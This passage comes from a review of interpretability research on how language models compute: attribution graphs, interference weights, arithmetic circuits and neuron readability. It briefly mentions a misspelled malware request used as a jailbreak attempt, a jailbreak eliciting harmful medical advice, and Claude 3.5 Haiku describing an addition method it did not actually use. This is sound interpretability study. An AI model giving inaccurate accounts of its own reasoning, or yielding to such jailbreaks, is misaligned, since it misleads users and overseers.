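| "Say a capital" feature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The contributions become the edges of the graph. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error term cannot trace it any further.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. When the model is forming an acronym, only the word's initial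 D matters, so researchers group the three together. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to group features automatically, but no method gave them all the groupings they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. The simplified graph shows these main paths:

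1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which favour the names of capitals in general.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin".

"Dallas" features also raise the score of "Austin" directly, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

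The graph describes the corrected copy, so they tested it by changing groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect on other features | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | |
| Suppress "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |
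| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The last test used the California features from the same question about Oakland. This result is the most convincing because the test changed only the intermediate step, and the model gave the answer expected from two-step reasoning.

The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they seem. If a graph has A activating B and B activating C, the way the researchers suppress A almost guarantees that B will weaken, so only the effect on C really tests the graph. They also had to push features to negative values, since setting them to zero often changed too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

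In code, the two steps would be `capital_of(state_of("Dallas"))`. To run this line on other cities, we need a table of cities and their states and a table of states and their capitals. The Dallas graph supplies only one row of each, and the Oakland graph supplies a second. The model has presumably learned many more rows, and it may use a shortcut for some cities but not others.

### How much the graphs leave out

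Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all successes, and even in these the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In one well-known example, the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

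Error terms account for part of what is missing. In one sample graph for the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39 per cent starts at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37 per cent traces back to the prompt. Unusual text is even harder to explain. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

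The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show the "can't answer" features, which the researchers found by comparing such questions with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin". In a program, this suppression would be a condition such as "decline unless the name is familiar", and code without that condition would behave differently on unfamiliar names.

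Finally, the corrected copy can give the right output through the wrong steps. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same small change in the copy and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are still informative about the original, since over 20 prompts the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original.

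### How the dictionary affects the features

A transcoder's set of features is called its dictionary. Superposition means the dictionary has to be learned, but many different dictionaries can describe the same activations. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, the network stored A and B together at the point (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with entries for A, B and C needs two active features to describe that point. A larger dictionary could include an entry for "A and B together" and need only one active feature. Training penalises active features, so it tends to favour such specific entries when the dictionary has room for them. For example, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas.

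Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve. Features became less general as the dictionary of features grew, but a smaller dictionary captures less of the computation. A rule extracted from the features would therefore split into different special cases depending on how many features the researchers chose to train.

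They also chose how strongly to penalise active features, partly by checking which settings gave readable graphs. A bigger dictionary also takes more compute to train. They estimate that training 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip, compared with 210 hours for 2 million features and a 2-billion-parameter model.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how a dictionary can change the algorithm a model appears to use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The replacement model built from it predicted the same token as the original 59 per cent of the time. Goodfire then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien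 had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons handle this task by raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but they were less tidy:

| Feature | When it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Largely regardless of the starting year | Mainly years above 60 |
| 461858 | Starting years from 06 to 14 | Years from about 10 to 30 |
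| 349410 | Starting year 11 only | Years around 11 |
| 399423 | Odd starting years | Even years |
| 402486 | Starting years below 27 | Low years, including wrong answers |

The neurons suggest a program with one comparison, "end year > start year", but some of these features look more like entries in a table of special cases. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and thinks that combining several prompts might remove distracting ones and give a cleaner circuit.

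### Explaining where a head attends

Because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the rule, which is to find the previous "Aunt" and copy the name that follows, much like the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted.

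Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover this rule by splitting up the attention score, which compares vectors from two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

(q₁ + q₂)ᵀM(k₁ + k₂) = q₁ᵀMk₁ + q₁ᵀMk₂ + q₂ᵀMk₁ + q₂ᵀMk₂

M combines the head's matrices for the two positions. With 200 active features at each position, the score has 40,000 terms, but researchers can start with the largest.

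The largest terms show two steps. At "Sally", some heads match a first name with the title before it and record that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues prevented these heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model stopped copying "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

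They also found an algorithm they had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the colour was right for a banana, and another set did so if it was wrong. The model didn't seem to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with "yellow". Changing the features the heads compared turned the answer from "Yes" to "No".

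Adding attention makes the number of paths grow rapidly from layer to layer again. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by splitting the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, which makes the graph more specific to its prompt. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer to "correct answer" features on the option "1945", but error terms hid part of how the model had computed those features.

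The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and the MLPs with more readable units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than today's best models.

### Interference between features

A program has to work on every prompt, so the fixed weights between features seem a better starting point than attribution graphs, which each describe a single prompt. Multiplying what one feature writes to the residual stream by what another reads from it gives a direct weight between them, called a virtual weight. But millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so even unrelated features have nonzero weights between them.

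*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates this with the same kind of toy network as *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network must reproduce its input, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. The −0.5 between each pair of features in the triangle is therefore an interference weight.

In language models, useful weights and interference overlap in size, so a simple cut-off can't separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and say that avoiding it was a major reason for studying one prompt at a time. They also worry that transcoders may eventually need billions of features. Even 30 million features form about 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs.

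Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation while the target is active. A weight of 0.9 between features that never occur together becomes zero, and a weight of 0.1 from a source that averages 3 becomes 0.3. This made the connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. But *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the result depends on the texts used for the averages. The method can also remove a real rule, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together. The weights were easiest to read when Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features involved in a narrow task, two-digit addition.

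*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies how much interference a trained one-layer transformer contains. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct weight from the last token, "IN", favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

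The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out all the virtual weights gives about 331 million. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight affects the output and removed those with the least effect:

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Compared with the original's parameters | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 331 million | 114 times | none |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.01 |
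| 15% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.07 |

Predictions became much worse when only 1 per cent of the virtual weights were kept, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has. A sample suggested that nearly half of the virtual weights help on average, though many help very little. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would make the model sparse enough to read, and think this would take a different set of features.

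### Combining many prompts

Several projects have tried to reduce the manual work and to compare graphs across prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a method for clustering features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out those worth studying. This saves labour, but it still produces a separate description for each prompt.

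*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines feature scores from different phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, and averages the rest across phrasings. The type of average affects how features rank. If one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others, an average designed to reward breadth gives them 1 and 0.25, whereas one designed to reward peaks gives them 1 and 2. The average that rewards breadth is more useful for finding a general rule, though the phrasings all express the same fact.

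In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) go furthest towards a general description. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a set of questions about state capitals, using the model's own neurons, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found to be as sparse as learned features. For each neuron and prompt, their software measures which input words activate the neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects across the prompts they share. One language model writes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's measurements from each description alone.

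On eight groups from the capitals task, predictions based on ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the actual input measurements and 0.81 with the output measurements. For descriptions written by people, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison favors the automatic descriptions because ADAG generates several candidates and keeps the one that scores best on this test. In a separate experiment, ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice.

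A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and a person still has to choose the number of groups. The descriptions are also in ordinary language, and a label such as "Texas" doesn't specify how to calculate that group's activity from that of the others. Running the circuit on a new city therefore still requires the original model.

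## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good task for testing whether a large language model contains a short program at all, because a table of sums, unlike a table of state capitals, can be shortened to a rule. MIPS extracted one such rule, the ripple-carry adder, from a recurrent network. Researchers have studied addition in several models and described what they found in quite different terms.

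### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature does, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph contains several parallel paths. In simplified form, they work like this:

1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
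2. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a look-up feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Together, the two results activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and the model writes 95.

In effect, the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. This gives the correct sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

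When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path stopped working but the estimate of size remained, and the model answered 98. The last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the simplified account doesn't predict every result.

The look-up step may seem like a clumsy detour, but the architecture requires something like it. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution p from the first to a contribution q from the second. For any such feature,

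[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Then both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too, which means the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate features that detect narrower cases, and later features that combine them.

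When asked how it had reached 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. A model's description of its program is therefore no substitute for extracting the program. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features that represented the full answer before the last layers, and described "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

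### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) by studying single neurons. They analysed Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used interchange interventions on one component at a time to find which components matter.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. In each of those 16 layers, Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 neurons with the largest effect, about 1.5 per cent of the total. These are some of them:

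| Operation | The neuron is most active when | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum is between 240 and 300 | 250 to 259 |
| Addition | the sum's tens digit is 6 | 164, 163, 464 and similar |
| Subtraction | the difference is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288 and similar |
| Subtraction | the two numbers are equal | 0 and other small numbers |
| Addition | the numbers are below 100 | no clear pattern |

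Neurons like the last one probably pass information to later layers. The others each raise the scores of plausible answers slightly, and the correct answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise it.

Software then compared each neuron with a library of rules that the researchers had written after looking at examples. For example, a neuron counts as following a rule that covers 1,000 problems if the rule includes at least 600 of the 1,000 problems that activate the neuron most. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation follow at least one rule. The remaining 9 per cent have no recognisable pattern.

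The circuit of whole heads and MLPs had an average faithfulness of 96 per cent, and it still scored highly with only the selected neurons in the later MLPs. However, this measure compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token. If the correct answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25, the ratio is 0.96 even though the circuit gets the problem wrong. (The published figure also adjusts for how well a fully ablated model does.)

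Ablation gives better evidence for the rules. Removing every neuron that follows one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each answer depends on several rules. The cause of the mistakes Llama3-8B made with no neurons removed is less obvious. The problems it got wrong matched more of the neurons' rules, on average, than the problems it got right, but the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

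### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. (With numbers up to 300 and no instructions in the prompt, Nikankin and colleagues had measured only 23 per cent for GPT-J and 30 per cent for Pythia-6.9B.)

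In all three models, nine values capture most of what matters about a number a:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As a increases, it moves along a line and around four circles at once, a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm from small transformers. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

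| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10, so the circles with shorter periods fix the last digit when the longer one is imprecise. With perfect precision, the circle of period 100 would be enough, except that the line would still be needed to tell 95 from 195. A line alone would be even less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a nearly perfect line to GPT-J's numbers (R² of 0.997) and used it to add. For answers up to 100, this was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. *Pre-trained Large Language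 Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described a similar combination of slow waves for size and fast waves for properties such as whether a number is odd.

To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one problem and inserted the helix's approximation of a number from a second problem. At the best layer, this raised the score of the second problem's answer by 7.21 points. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34 points, and inserting a fitted polynomial raised it by 3.09. The researchers then selected 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and replaced each one's input with a fitted sum of waves in a, b and a + b. With all the other neurons fixed at their averages, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the selected neurons' real inputs.

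Attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these MLPs use the standard trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation, so the account is missing its crucial step. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, which probably uses a modified algorithm.

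GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix fairly well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart, such as 85, 95 and 105, have the same positions on the three shorter circles and differ only on the circle of period 100 and the line. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely to involve a carry than the other wrong answers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the way the model reads its answer from the helix.

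### Symbols, words and code

A model might add differently when it sees "36 + 59" than when it reads the same sum in a word problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they listed the 200 most important neurons in each later layer. In Llama-3-8B, 784 addition neurons were on all three lists.

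Naganna and colleagues then took sums that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit that sometimes ends up in the wrong state. However, many of these neurons respond to the result, so copying their activations largely copies the answer, which makes the repair less surprising.

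The shared neurons kept the same roles only partly across formats. For addition, 53.9 per cent of them followed exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, well above the 5 per cent expected by chance. For multiplication, 20.1 per cent did. A program extracted from one format would therefore include many of the right neurons for another, but might describe their roles wrongly.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also suggests that models reuse one procedure. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by adding in base 10, then converting the result. For example, the model computes six months after August as month 14, then converts that to February. The study isolated only 28 neurons that write to the waves involved.

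### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from accounts that describe the same system at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and its activity is also a wave of period 10. Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard their features as precise and rough versions of the clock, and say that some of the less readable ones may be artefacts of cutting a circle into pieces. But other important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, can't be described as waves in this way.

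The accounts differ about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. If the MLPs rotate angles, addition is a single operation and each neuron computes part of it, much as each neuron in Yip and colleagues' analysis supplied one rectangle of an integral. If the MLPs instead look up many narrow cases, the helix for a + b may only describe their combined output. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

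Different models may also add numbers in different ways. When models learn addition from scratch and the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the resulting representations depend on the optimiser. If the answer needs several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. *Close enough?* (2026) cites other work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

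### What extraction would return

A few lines of code can implement the helix account by converting each number to four angles and a length, adding them, and choosing the answer that matches best. Without rounding errors, this code always gives the correct sum, so its answers would differ from GPT-J's on the 19.5 per cent of problems that GPT-J gets wrong.

The program `a + b` agrees with Llama3.1-8B on 98 per cent of these sums, which exceeds the 90 per cent that Huang and colleagues required of their RASP programs. Anyone could write `a + b` without looking inside the model, so agreement on outputs is weak evidence here that a program came from the network.

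The version that Kantamneni and Tegmark ran inside GPT-J imitated internal steps, but it wasn't short. Their formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 for all 4,587, and it relies on GPT-J's weights to turn the neurons' activity into an answer. A table of the model's answers would be shorter, with 10,000 entries, and would match the model exactly.

Written as a program, Nikankin and colleagues' account would be a list of up to 3,200 rules for each operation. Each rule would need a condition and the amount by which it raises or lowers each possible answer. With 1,000 possible answers, the program would contain up to 3.2 million of these amounts, whereas a lookup table of answers for all pairs from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries. Short descriptions such as "favour 150 to 180" would shorten the rules, but they never ran a model with such rules in place of its neurons,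 so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

### Whether a short exact program exists

An exact program has to reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It could be written as `a + b` followed by a list of exceptions. If GPT-J's 1,950 mistakes followed no pattern, it would take about 7,100 bits, or 890 bytes, to record which sums it gets wrong, and more to record the wrong answers. That is still a small file, but the list grows with the number of problems. The program never has to be larger than the network itself, since the network's weights already generate every mistake.

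There is reason to doubt that a program much shorter than the weights would match the model's answers exactly over a wide range of problems. Training rewards correct predictions, not brevity, and a model with billions of weights has room for thousands of overlapping rules. Each answer then results from many small contributions. When two answers are almost tied, any of them can decide the result, so a program that leaves out the small contributions will sometimes choose a different answer. This is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that mistakes come from slightly weaker support for the correct answer.

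The length of a program extracted from a circuit depends on the choice of variables. A network trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency until a different transform showed that it used only a few. Similarly, a single angle might replace the rules about last digits that describe hundreds of neurons.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a variable that accounts for mistakes too. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

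Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. If the current column adds up to 8 and the next two to 9 each, then Φ is 0.99, the carry is 0 and the digit is 8. But if noise raises the estimate by 0.02 to 1.01, the carry becomes 1 and the model writes 9. Mistakes should therefore be off by one and occur mostly when Φ is close to a whole number, as Wen and colleagues observed. They could also correct many mistakes by checking the model's internal column sum against its estimate of Φ.

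This description is much shorter than a list of rules, and it explains why some sums are harder than others. But it treats the noise as random, so it gives only the probability of a mistake on a particular sum. In the network, the same input normally produces the same noise, which comes from everything else the model computes at that point. A program that predicted each mistake would have to compute all of that too.

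## Are single neurons readable in large models?

The simplest variables for an extracted program would be the network's own neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found simple rules for most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, and several studies from late 2026 argue that single neurons in language models are much more readable than researchers had thought. For years, most researchers expected these neurons to be unreadable because each seemed to do several unrelated jobs, so they trained transcoders and other dictionaries of features.

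### Why neurons looked tangled

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One possible explanation is superposition, in which each feature has its own combination of neurons and every neuron takes part in several features. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy networks enter superposition abruptly, which they call a phase change. If large models also represent features in superposition, the choice of which concepts share a neuron is almost arbitrary, and nobody can recover the features by reading neurons one at a time.

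A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could store feature A as (0.71, 0.71) and feature B as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron is active for both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons and the features don't interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They add that dictionary methods can find readable features even without superposition, so the success of those methods doesn't prove superposition either.

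### How many features a layer can compute

A layer can store far more features than it has neurons. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, n neurons can store roughly exp(Cn) features, where C depends on how much overlap we allow. But MLP neurons also compute new features from old ones, and a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store.

Suppose a layer receives m yes-or-no features and has to detect every pair that occurs together. Without superposition, each pair needs its own neuron, such as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when a and b are both 1, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues showed how a layer can compute all the pairs approximately with a number of neurons that grows only as m^(2/3), as long as few features are active at once. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, though constants and logarithmic factors make the real number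 of neurons larger. Each neuron mixes many features, and a later layer has to combine many neurons to read off one pair.

That layer computes every pair, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs matter. Adler and Shavit, also in 2024, studied networks that must compute a particular list of m features. Specifying which pairs are on the list takes about m log m bits. A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² weights, each holding a limited number of bits, so m can't be much larger than n²/log n. Adler and Shavit also described networks that come close to this limit.

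For deep networks, in which errors could build up from layer to layer, Hänni and colleagues gave a construction that handles about n^1.5 features per layer. With 1,000 neurons and all constants ignored, the numbers are roughly:

| What the layer does | Growth | Features for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computes one feature per neuron | n | 1,000 |
| Computes in superposition, deep network | n^1.5 | 32,000 |
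| Computes a particular list, upper limit | n²/log n | 100,000 |
| Only stores features | exp(Cn) | 485 million if C = 0.02 |

These constructions use hand-designed weights, so they show what is possible but not what training produces. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes one supposed example from a trained network, which appeared to compute twice as many functions as it had neurons.

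Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably use superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and she thinks correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition method, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs computed many more features than they have neurons, we would expect more pieces. However, that result comes from a single four-layer model.

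### The classic examples reread

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

A second example had seemed to show a network using superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing "car" in this combination so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

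He also retrained the network with architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for different cars, but they did not combine unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not explain arbitrary mixtures in vision models, because if it did, smaller networks should have more of them.

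He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were an arbitrary mixture.

However, people who know that cats and cars share a neuron will look for something the two have in common, and may easily find it whether or not the neuron responds to it. One check would be to mix pairs of inputs that activate the same neuron with pairs taken from different neurons, and ask judges how related the inputs in each pair are without telling them which pairs are which.

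### What 90 per cent of poles means

Cammarata's headline figure for language models is about poles, which come from the way neurons in many recent models work. Such a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each of these two signs a pole.

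In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. By its most generous measure, a 2023 OpenAI project that he had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model.

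A neuron with two readable poles may still do two different things. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole.

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one function under a high threshold but several related ones under a low threshold. Setting the threshold as a percentile of all activations, instead of a fraction of the strongest one, changes the estimate too. Cammarata acknowledges these choices and considers the exact score unimportant. When he examined small samples of strong activations more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

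Errors in the tools can also make a neuron seem less readable than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

### Predicting when a neuron is active

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested descriptions of neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

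They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts on every run, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron's weak activations therefore matter little for predicting text, which gives some support to counting only the strong ones.

Next, they examined what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases by their connections is a better basis for a program than grouping them by the similarity of the texts, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron.

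Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. In the range of strong activations, inserting these estimates repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
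- A model wrote text based on the description, and this activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

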